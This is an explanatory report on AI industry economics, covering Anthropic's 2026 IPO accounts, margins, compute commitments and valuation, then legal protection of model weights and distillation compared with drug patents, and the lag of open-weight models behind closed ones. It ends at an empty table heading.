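Zhipu and MiniMax, which went public in January 2026, are tiny by comparison. In the periods shown, Zhipu spent more than eight times its revenue on research, and MiniMax more than three times. Their sales have probably grown a lot since, but MiniMax may earn little from the popularity of its M2.5 model because other companies can host it too.

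### Anthropic's three quarters

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. A week later the company added third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that auditors had not checked the 2026 figures.

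| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −3.39 | −5.56 | −9.86 |
| Donation matching | Not separate | Not separate | −1.96 |
| All other costs | −3.01 | −5.03 | −5.70 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −0.6 | 2.24 | 2.46 |

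MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one in the last seven. Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on short-term compute rentals, which were priced well above its multi-year contracts and made up $5.0 billion, or half, of its compute bill. Much of that $5.0 billion may have gone to SpaceX, whose contract with Anthropic comes to $3.75 billion a quarter.

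Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much extra it paid for short-term compute, but a small premium would explain the loss. If the short-term compute cost 13 percent more than the same capacity under a long contract, Anthropic would have broken even at the long-contract price. If it cost twice as much, paying the long-contract price instead would have given Anthropic an operating profit of $1.9 billion. This premium is the clearest sign in the accounts that owners of compute are collecting a scarcity rent. Anthropic hopes to stop paying it by building its own dedicated capacity, which Nolan says the company calls Anthropic Direct.

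The other unusual item is the cost of matching employees' gifts to charity. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) puts it at $1.96 billion. This non-cash charge has little to do with how profitable selling models is. Anthropic excludes it, along with share-based pay, from its adjusted operating profit. The adjusted operating margin was 19 percent in the second quarter and 15 percent in the third.

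It makes sense to exclude the donation matching, but stock pay is a real cost because employees would want cash if they didn't get shares. Excluding only the donation matching gives a third-quarter margin of about 8 percent, almost the same as in the second quarter. On this measure, Anthropic's business was modestly profitable in both quarters, and neither the 974-million profit nor the 567-million loss is a good guide to how it changed.

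Compute suppliers received a much larger share of Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter than in the second. Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion and its compute costs by $2.2 billion, so 32 cents of each additional dollar went to compute. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents of each additional dollar. Some of that compute was for training models that Anthropic had yet to sell.

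Price cuts and discounts took roughly $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the two quarters, slightly more than its operating loss. Anthropic would have broken even at the old prices if customers had bought just as much, but they probably would have bought less. The third quarter ended eight days after Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5.5, so most of the effect of that cut will appear in later accounts. Sacra's *Anthropic* lists Fable 5.1 at $50 per million output tokens, and its successor, Fable 5.2, costs $40.

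Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares that are now worth $5 billion, the company records a $4 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. These losses grow when a company is doing well, and they only divide its value between groups of investors.

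### Where each dollar went

Anthropic's third-quarter results can be restated as a division of each dollar that customers paid.

| July to September 2026 | Cents of each dollar |
|---|---|
| Short-term compute | 29 |
| Other compute and infrastructure | 29 |
| Stock pay for staff | About 6 |
| Donation matching | 12 |
| Cash salaries, fees to clouds, marketing and everything else | 27 |
| Owners | −3 |
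| Total | 100 |

Anthropic's stock pay is estimated at about $1.07 billion. Its adjusted profit was $3.03 billion higher than its reported result, and the estimate is that difference minus the donation matching.

The 27 cents are harder to divide. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at mid-year. If each cost $500,000 a year in cash, salaries took about 4 cents, and staff received about 10 cents in all. Cloud providers such as Amazon take a cut when they sell Claude to their own customers. If they keep 20% of those sales, their cut is about 8 cents of Anthropic's average dollar of revenue. That leaves 15 cents for marketing, outside contractors, data, lawyers and other expenses.

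On these assumptions, compute suppliers and clouds received about 66 cents of each dollar, and Anthropic's owners lost 3 cents. The 66 cents is revenue before the suppliers' and clouds' own costs, while the 3-cent loss is after all of Anthropic's costs, including training future models. If Anthropic used half its compute for training and research, 29 of the 58 cents it spent on compute were an investment that its owners may recover.

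### What the clouds take

More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where companies can add Claude to a cloud bill they already pay. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each of the three or how much it pays them. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to demand these figures.

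Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys an Anthropic model through a cloud marketplace, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue and the cloud provider's share as a sales and marketing cost. When a customer buys an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI counts only its own share, about 20 cents of each dollar. Both methods are legal. If Anthropic had recorded only 20 cents of each marketplace dollar, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $11.5 billion, a third lower. Its adjusted profit would have been the same, but its adjusted margin would have been 21 percent instead of 15 percent. Comparing the two developers' revenue or margins without correcting for this difference is therefore misleading.

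As Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis understand Anthropic's agreement with Amazon, Amazon receives a fixed fee for the servers and a share of the revenue from sales through Bedrock, its marketplace for models. Further terms apply once sales pass certain levels. They estimate that Bedrock's operating margin was about 55 percent in early 2026, well above Amazon's margin on renting out AI servers. Bedrock brought in about 4 percent of AWS's revenue but accounted for 30 percent of the increase in AWS's gross profit over the year.

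Under a revenue share, the supplier's income rises with the developer's. This resembles strong evidence that owners of compute will collect the profits. But part of the 55 percent pays Amazon for taking more risk than an ordinary landlord, since nobody has promised to use its servers for five years. Another part comes from Amazon's existing customers, who find it convenient to buy everything in one place. Oracle and the smaller clouds also own servers, but according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues they have almost no business of this kind. The higher margin seems to go to companies that have both the servers and the customers.

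Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic. Rijo reports that in one quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its stake than from its entire advertising business. Most of that income presumably reflects Anthropic's rising valuation, since the company has barely made a profit to share. A cloud provider that owns part of a developer could charge it less for compute and recover the difference later through its shares, and this would not appear in either company's accounts.

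### How good are the estimated margins?

SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on inference was −94 percent in 2024, 38 percent in 2025 and in the mid-60s by May 2026. Nishball and colleagues, at the same firm, put it above 70 percent that spring. The 2025 estimate is close to the 40 percent gross margin that The Information reported for Anthropic that year, as cited by Epoch AI.

The prospectus can neither confirm nor rule out 70 percent, because Anthropic reports the compute for customers and the compute for research as a single cost. In the third quarter that cost was 58 percent of revenue. If t is the share of compute used for training and research, the gross margin is

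g = 1 − 0.58(1 − t).

| Share of compute for training and research | Cost of serving customers | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $9.9 billion | 42% |
| 40% | $5.9 billion | 65% |
| 50% | $4.9 billion | 71% |
| 60% | $3.9 billion | 77% |

A margin of 70 percent therefore requires about half of Anthropic's compute to go to training and research, the share Amodei expects the industry to settle at. If that share were 60 percent, Dylan Patel's figure, the margin would be higher. Even if all of Anthropic's compute went to running its models, the margin would be 42 percent, so Anthropic is charging far more than the models cost to run.

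The formula leaves out cloud providers' share of revenue. If that share is 8 cents of the average dollar and counts as a direct cost of serving customers, a margin of 71 percent falls to 63 percent. This could explain much of the gap between SemiAnalysis's lower and higher estimates. The margin also appears to have fallen because compute became more expensive. If half of compute went to training in both quarters, the margin would have been 76 percent in the second quarter and 71 percent in the third.

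SemiAnalysis has a decent record on Anthropic. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) forecast a profit of over $1 billion for the third quarter in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*. The quarter ended with an operating loss, but without the donation matching, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. They seem to have understood the business but missed the donation matching, which no model of token prices would have predicted.

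### Promises of 895 billion dollars

Anthropic's spending commitments, about $895.4 billion by early November, stretch to 2045.

| When the money is due | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion | $30 billion |

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic was spending $39 billion a year on compute. If compute stays at 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need annual revenue of $200 billion, about three times the third-quarter rate, to support spending of $116 billion a year. Its revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so another tripling is conceivable. But it would require adding far more dollars of revenue than the last one did, and Anthropic warns investors that its revenue may not grow at all.

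About $213.8 billion of the total is for arrangements that Anthropic can end or that begin only if certain conditions are met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The total also excludes contracts with no fixed amount, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. Some contracts require payment even for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic could not cancel about $441 billion, or 70 percent, of the $630 billion committed under seven contracts in the original filing.

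Anthropic owes Google's cloud business alone at least $121.3 billion, about as much as Google's total third-quarter revenue, which Caijing puts at $127.6 billion. Anthropic's own customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September, a fifth of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers within a year.

Long contracts protect Anthropic from high short-term prices, but if demand is lower than expected, its owners bear the loss first. Anthropic could wait out weak demand for a while, because it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Sacra reports that its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over nine months, partly because stock pay and donation matching reduce profit without using cash.

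Anthropic is also starting to buy chips and install them in data centers that other companies run. Tully estimates that chips and related equipment make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost, and notes that Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic comes to own many chips, its accounts will combine income from models with income from scarce compute, as Google's already do.

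### Have the models paid for themselves?

Outsiders can't fully test Amodei's claim that each model earns back its own cost, because Anthropic doesn't publish what each model cost to train, how much revenue it brought in or how long it sold. A rough test is possible for the first nine months of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion, compute cost $18.8 billion and everything else cost $15.7 billion.

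Suppose half the compute, or $9.4 billion, served customers. Selling models then left Anthropic with

33.2 − 9.4 − 15.7 = 8.1 billion dollars

before any training costs. According to the report that Epoch AI cites, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. If the models it sold in 2026 came out of that budget, they earned back their training cost almost twice over, much like the model in Amodei's example.

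But Anthropic released several new models during 2026 and trained them at least partly that year. If the whole $9.4 billion of 2026 training compute went into models that were already on sale, the bill rises to $13.5 billion and Anthropic is $5.4 billion short. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, and those models will also keep earning for a few months. So the accounts are consistent with either a healthy profit or a loss on each model. The answer depends on which year's training costs are charged to which year's sales, and only Anthropic can work that out.

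### What a price of 2 trillion dollars means

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Two days earlier, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The company sold them at $83, and they closed at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The offering raised about $81 billion, more than any before it. Before the sale, Tully had reported an expected company valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion.

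It is tempting to explain such a price by growth, since revenue in the third quarter was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. But growth alone cannot make a company worth more than the money invested in it. Let K be the money invested, R the yearly return the company earns on it, r the normal return and g the rate at which the company grows by reinvesting. If these rates stay constant, with g below r, the company is worth V, where

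V/K = (R − g)/(r − g).

If the company earns only the normal return, R equals r and V equals K, however fast it grows. If it also earns a rent, growth multiplies the value of that rent. Suppose the normal return is 10 percent and the company earns 20 percent. The company is then worth twice what investors put in if it doesn't grow, three times if it grows at 5 percent, and six times if it grows at 8 percent.

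After the share sale, Anthropic had roughly $210 billion in cash and investments and owned little equipment. Its $2 trillion valuation was more than nine times that amount. Under the formula, a company growing 5 percent a year would need a return of more than 50 percent a year forever to justify that valuation. Anthropic's early growth will be much faster and its later returns lower, but the price makes sense only if investors expect very large rents.

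Repaying the cost of past training can explain little of the price. By the end of June, investors had put $141 billion into Anthropic, and it still held almost $132 billion, so it had used up less than $10 billion. Even if nine other companies had each lost that much trying to do the same thing, a fair reward for the risk would be perhaps a few hundred billion dollars.

Investors can agree on Anthropic's share price without agreeing on where its rents will come from. Some may expect it to keep the best models, and others may think its customers will find it hard to leave. It could also profit from long-term compute contracts if market prices rise far above what it has agreed to pay, and would then collect a scarcity rent that its suppliers gave up.

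The investors may also be wrong, as Nordhaus suspected they were about internet companies in the 1990s. Professional estimates of Anthropic's value differ widely. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook valued the company at $1.42 trillion, or $1.27 trillion if it spends more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue doesn't keep up. Brookhart and colleagues thought Anthropic could become the first company worth $6 trillion.

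## Legal protection of model weights, compared with drug patents

Anthropic's share price makes sense only if the company can, for many years, stop rivals from selling something just as good. Drug companies do this with patents. A model developer has no comparable right, and it can lose its advantage if someone steals the weights, or if a rival trains on the model's answers or builds an equally good model from scratch. American law protects developers fairly well against theft, poorly against training on answers and hardly at all against independent development.

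| Protection in the United States | Copying the product | Learning from the product to make a similar one | Inventing an equal product independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in weights | Probably doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Patent on an AI method | Stops it only if the copy uses the method | Same | Same |
| Trade secret | Stops theft while the weights stay secret | Probably doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
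| Contract terms | Bind only customers who agreed | Same, and may be hard to enforce | Don't stop it |
| Patent on a drug | Stops it | Stops it if the new drug is within the patent's claims | Stops it for the same compound |

### Copyright in weights

Copyright would be useful to developers because it binds even people who never agreed to a contract. A developer could sue anyone who copied its weights, including someone who had found them on a website.

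But the cost of training doesn't make weights eligible for copyright. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that a phone company had no copyright in its alphabetical listings, because compiling them took work but no creativity. A work also needs a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image that he said his AI system had made on its own. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal court ruled against him in 2023, an appeals court agreed in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

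*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that model weights probably fail two tests for copyright. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets billions of numbers that nobody picked individually. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely a procedure for turning questions into answers.

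A developer could reply that people can't read object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, yet copyright protects it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of a program that someone wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. That seems right, though they treat the question as unsettled. A developer could also argue that its model is a compressed copy of training material it owns. But authors suing AI companies make almost the same argument, so winning with it would help the developer's own opponents.

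In 2023, copies of Meta's first Llama model spread without permission. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting the weights, but gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

Even a clear copyright in weights wouldn't stop distillation, because a distilled model has weights of its own. Claiming copyright in the answers it was trained on doesn't work either. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that AI-generated text is copyrighted only if a person contributed enough to it. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign their customers whatever rights they have in the answers.

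### Patents on methods and models

A developer can patent a new training method or network design. Google has a patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, but its rivals have built transformers for years.

Patenting a trained model is much harder. American law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court that hears patent cases rejected patents on using ordinary machine learning to schedule television programs and live events. An applicant must also explain the invention well enough for others to reproduce it. Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, concludes that patents in this area seldom meet either requirement.

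A patent on the exact weights would also be easy to avoid. A rival with the file could train the model a little longer, which would change many of the weights but leave it about as good as before. A drug patent is harder to avoid because it usually covers the molecule, often with a family of close relatives. A rival that alters the molecule may lose the medical effect and has to run new clinical trials.

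A developer that applies for a patent also gives up secrecy, because the patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months. Every rival could then read the method, including rivals in countries where the developer has no patent, and the developer could rarely tell whether one of them was using it inside a private data center. A patent also takes about two years to obtain, while Zhang and colleagues saw frontier models lose half their share of revenue in twelve weeks.

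### Trade secrets and theft

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. The weights of a closed model and its developer's training methods both fit this definition well.

Stealing trade secrets can be a crime. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had taken more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and data centers while setting up an AI company in China.

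Companies can also sue. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li had admitted in writing to stealing secrets about its Grok system. Suits against an accused employee's new employer are harder to win. xAI also sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed that case in June 2026 without letting xAI amend its complaint, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Apple filed its own trade-secret suit against OpenAI in July 2026.

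One difficulty is proving that a rival used what it received. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that developers can't fully explain how a model acquired a particular ability, so an outsider will struggle to trace it to a stolen file. Stolen weights should be easier to trace than stolen know-how, since many of the numbers in a copy would still match the original.

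If an employee posted the weights of a model that cost $1 billion to develop, the developer could sue, but the employee could never repay that sum. Nor could a lawsuit make the weights secret again once everyone could download them.

### Whether distillation is theft

American trade-secret law allows a company to discover a secret independently, or to take apart a product it has lawfully obtained and learn how it works. A company that distills a model uses only answers that any customer could have received, and never enters the developer's computers or sees the weights.

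Developers can argue that mass questioning of a model differs from dismantling a purchased machine, because the machine's buyer has bought everything inside it, while the developer has deliberately sold only answers. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes a theory in which the secret is everything the model has learned, and mass questioning extracts it piece by piece.

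*Compulife v. Newman* gives this theory some support. Compulife sold software for comparing life insurance quotes, and a competitor used software to collect a huge number of those quotes. A federal appeals court allowed the trade-secret claim to go ahead even though anyone could look up individual quotes online. Sokhansanj thinks the case is a poor match for distillation because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. The competitor also ended up with a copy of part of that database, whereas distillation produces a different model.

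Sokhansanj concludes that a claim would very probably fail on the facts developers had described by July 2026. He says the result could be different if someone extracted a model's full private reasoning (the steps it works through before answering), but he saw no evidence of that. In October, Anthropic alleged that large volumes of requests were extracting reasoning from Claude (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). If Anthropic can prove this and show that it had tried to hide the reasoning, it has a much better case.

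Courts have had few chances to decide this question. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI system, accused the Canadian company Pathway Medical of using carefully written prompts to steal its secrets, according to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law. Sokhansanj mentions a suit over similar tactics that settled before a judge ruled on the merits.

### The law outside the United States

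European law is similar on secrecy but makes contracts more important. The legal blog post *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* notes that the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it. *AI distillation and the law*, from the Australian university publication Monash Lens, also compares distillation to lawful reverse engineering and expects contracts to decide most disputes.

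The EU also has a database right, which the United States lacks. It lasts 15 years and protects companies that invest heavily in collecting or checking existing information. It doesn't cover investment in creating new data, so it probably doesn't protect weights either. Since 1988, Britain has had a rule that gives copyright to works a computer generates without a human author, though the government consulted on abolishing it in 2024. The lack of a human author matters less under that rule, but a developer would still have to show that its weights are original.

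China may offer more protection against direct copying. In a case reported in 2025, a Beijing court ruled that a rival app had competed unfairly by copying the structure and parameters of an AI photo filter belonging to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The court relied on unfair-competition law, so it didn't have to decide whether the parameters had an author. A company that distilled a model instead of copying it could argue that its case was different.

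### Terms that forbid training rivals

Intellectual property law gives developers so little protection that they rely on their terms of service. The newsletter post *Distilling the arguments down* notes that OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that companies have gained exclusive control over what AI systems learn, even though copyright law deliberately leaves it unprotected.

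In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would not look unusual for a programmer who uses Claude every day. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate in April that OpenAI and Google had also found Chinese companies distilling their models, and that they and Anthropic regarded this as a breach of contract.

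Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts will enforce such terms reliably. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a customer posts a million answers online, a rival that trains on them is not bound by the developer's terms.

Federal copyright law can also override a private contract that tries to create a similar right. The lyrics website Genius, which didn't own the lyrics, sued Google for allegedly copying them in breach of its terms. In 2022 an appeals court in New York ruled that copyright law overrode the contract claim. An appeals court in Chicago took a different view in 1996, when it enforced a license on a disc of uncopyrighted phone listings. A developer might do better than Genius by arguing that its terms restrict training and competition, which copyright law doesn't regulate. But a ban on competition could raise antitrust problems.

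When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no developer was known to have sued anyone for breaking such terms, and a successful suit might not bring in much. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the answers would cost $800,000 at $25 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus in early 2026, and the account holders may already have paid for them. Courts usually base damages for breach of contract on what the victim lost. Anthropic would have trouble proving how many customers it lost because a rival's model improved, and it would also have to collect the damages from a company in China.

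The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, may be more useful. Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, it generally doesn't cover ordinary breaches of terms of service. Sokhansanj thinks the law could still apply when a company that a developer has blocked uses false identities to regain access. That would punish the deception but leave the training itself legal, and a company could avoid liability by getting the answers from someone else.

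Developers also distill one another's models. Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that xAI had trained to some extent on OpenAI's models, and said that AI companies generally do this. A developer that sued a rival over distillation might have to explain its own use of the practice.

### The 2026 bills on distillation

American lawmakers have responded by treating distillation as a matter of national security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would make the State Department publish a list of foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks". The government could then freeze their American assets and consider restricting exports to them. As introduced in April, the bill covers anyone who uses fake credentials to extract a model's abilities. It also covers anyone who trains on a model's output against the owner's terms, so developers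 would in effect write rules that the government enforces against foreigners.

The bill applies only to foreign companies, so it would not stop xAI from continuing to distill OpenAI's models, though a French developer that did the same could end up on the list. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026), but in mid-November Hansen was still urging the government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). Zhou notes that as of October the government had not restricted exports to any Chinese company over distillation.

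A milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have a federal standards agency define distillation attacks and write voluntary advice on preventing them. Pat Harrigan, one of its sponsors, said that foreign rivals can stay 6 to 12 months behind American developers while spending 5 to 10 percent as much (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). If that is roughly right, a leading developer that spends $10 billion on a model could soon face a competing model that cost $500 million to $1 billion.

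AI companies disagree about distillation. In July 2026, Microsoft led an open letter defending it as a widely used technique, and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic did not sign, and three days after the letter it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sell chips or computing capacity and can profit from many cheap models, while Anthropic depends on a few expensive ones.

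The government's position is awkward too. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) points out that on September 1 the Justice Department defended OpenAI's right to train on copyrighted articles, while Washington calls Chinese training on American models an attack. The two cases differ because the Chinese training involved thousands of accounts opened under false names, which reading a website usually doesn't. But a general right to stop others from learning from a model's answers would be hard to reconcile with developers' defense of their own training.

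For now, Anthropic relies mainly on technical defenses. Zhou describes one that stops customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

### Licensing the weights

A developer can also let other companies run its weights in return for money or other help. Microsoft has the best-known such license. Terms announced in October 2025 let it use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and gave it a stake of about 27 percent in the company.

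The companies revised the deal in April 2026. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can sell its models through other clouds. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of the models. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, with a cap on the total. Press reports put that share at 20 percent, which would be $2.6 billion on OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

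The owner of a technology rarely pays its licensee. Microsoft got these terms by investing billions of dollars and supplying computing capacity before OpenAI had much revenue, so the payments are partly a return on that risk. The license also gives OpenAI a competitor with the same models. If OpenAI raises its price, Microsoft can run the models for its own customers and keep what those customers pay.

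Open-weight licenses bring in much less. Meta lets most companies use Llama for free. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a version came out needs a separate license, which Meta can refuse. Few companies are that large, and most of them compete with Meta, so the rule seems meant to keep rivals from using Llama rather than to raise money. Court filings showed in 2025 that Meta receives a share of revenue from some companies that host Llama.

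Moonshot's licenses for Kimi K2 and K2.5 require a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot said Cursor's use was part of an authorized commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

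If weights have no copyright, the developer can still enforce these licenses as contracts against companies that agreed to them, but perhaps not against a company that got the file from someone else. Large companies may comply anyway, because a lawsuit could cost more than displaying a name.

### How drug companies keep rivals out

A patent gives a drug company much more control. A competitor that independently discovers the same molecule still can't sell it until the patent expires. Patents last 20 years from the date of application. Testing and approval use up part of that time, but American law can restore up to five years of it. New drugs typically have about 12 to 14 years of sales before generic versions arrive.

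The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides a separate form of protection. A generic manufacturer can normally get approval by showing that its product works the same way in the body as the original, without repeating the expensive clinical trials. For most new compounds, the manufacturer must wait at least four or five years before applying this way. For biologics, which are medicines made from living cells, the wait is 12 years from approval.

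The FDA rule resembles what developers want from a ban on distillation. A company that trains on the answers of another developer's model relies on that developer's expensive work, much as a generic manufacturer relies on the original trials. If Congress copied the FDA rule, it would forbid such training for a fixed period and then allow it. During that period, rivals could still train comparable models with their own data.

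Once a drug's protection ends, its price depends mostly on how many companies make it. The FDA study *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (Conrad and Lutter, 2019) compared what manufacturers received for generics with the price of the brand-name drug before it had competition, using drugs whose first generics appeared between 2015 and 2017.

| Generic manufacturers | Reduction from the earlier brand price | Price if the brand drug cost $100 |
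|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | $61 |
| 2 | 54% | $46 |
| 4 | 79% | $21 |
| 6 or more | More than 95% | Less than $5 |

Generic drug markets need more than the two sellers in Bertrand's model to drive the price down to cost, partly because each company must first set up production and get regulatory approval.

Open-weight models go through a faster version of this, as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did when dozens of companies began selling it. DeepSeek had already priced the model low and given away the weights, so there was little profit for the others to compete away. Closed models don't go through this process, because their developers never have to publish the weights. Competitors sell different models, which customers may not accept as substitutes.

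### Whether protection made drug companies rich

Ledley and colleagues compared the accounts of 35 large drug companies with those of 357 other large American companies from 2000 to 2018 (*Profitability of Large Pharmaceutical Companies Compared With Other Large Public Companies*, *JAMA*, 2020).

| Median yearly profit as a share of revenue | Drug companies | Other companies | Gap after adjustment |
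|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 76.5% | 37.4% | 30.5 points |
| Profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization | 29.4% | 19.0% | 9.2 points |
| Net profit | 13.8% | 7.7% | 3.6 points |

The last column includes only companies that report research spending and adjusts for size and year. Drug companies' gross margins were far higher than other companies', but the gap in net profit was small and barely statistically significant, because research, marketing and other costs used up most of the difference. Anthropic's accounts look similar so far, with a gross margin of probably around 70 percent and an operating margin of about 8 percent, excluding the donation matching.

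Ledley and colleagues studied large companies, so many failed startups are missing from their figures. They also measured profit against revenue rather than the money invested, which makes it hard to tell how much of the profit was rent. Even so, the comparison does little to support the idea that strong patents lead to enormous net profits across an industry. A patent on one drug doesn't stop a rival from developing a different drug for the same disease, and companies spend heavily trying to do this.

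A single successful drug is worth far more than a successful model with the same initial income, because the drug's income lasts much longer. A drug that earns $1 billion a year in gross profit for 13 years is worth about $7 billion at launch, at a discount rate of 10 percent. A model that starts out earning at the same rate, but whose income halves every twelve weeks, is worth about a third of a billion. To be worth as much as the drug, it would have to start at more than twenty times the drug's yearly rate. This comparison understates what a model is worth to its developer, because a model's revenue falls more slowly than its market share when the market is growing, and many customers move to the same developer's next model.

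Frontier AI therefore has the cost structure of the drug business, with expensive research, cheap copies and high gross margins. Developers have an advantage over drug companies because the law never forces them to give up a secret after a fixed period. But they lack the right to exclude someone who arrives at the same result independently. An effective ban on distillation would help them against cheaper followers, and it could raise the limit that open-weight models put on prices. It would not stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from independently training equally good models and undercutting one another.

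## How long a lead in model quality lasts

Open-weight models take between three and eight months to reach about the same quality as a new closed model, according to most estimates from 2026. A drug company, by comparison, usually has more than a decade before generic versions of a new drug arrive.

### The measured gap

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones. Between January and May 2026 the average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

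The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026 and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of two months rather than eight.

Several other tests followed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can attack computer systems. AISI's July results appear in the newsletter Import AI (2026), and its latest are in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Epoch AI also ran cyber tests, which Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind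 on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes its test of visual reasoning, which asked models about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Test in 2026 | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
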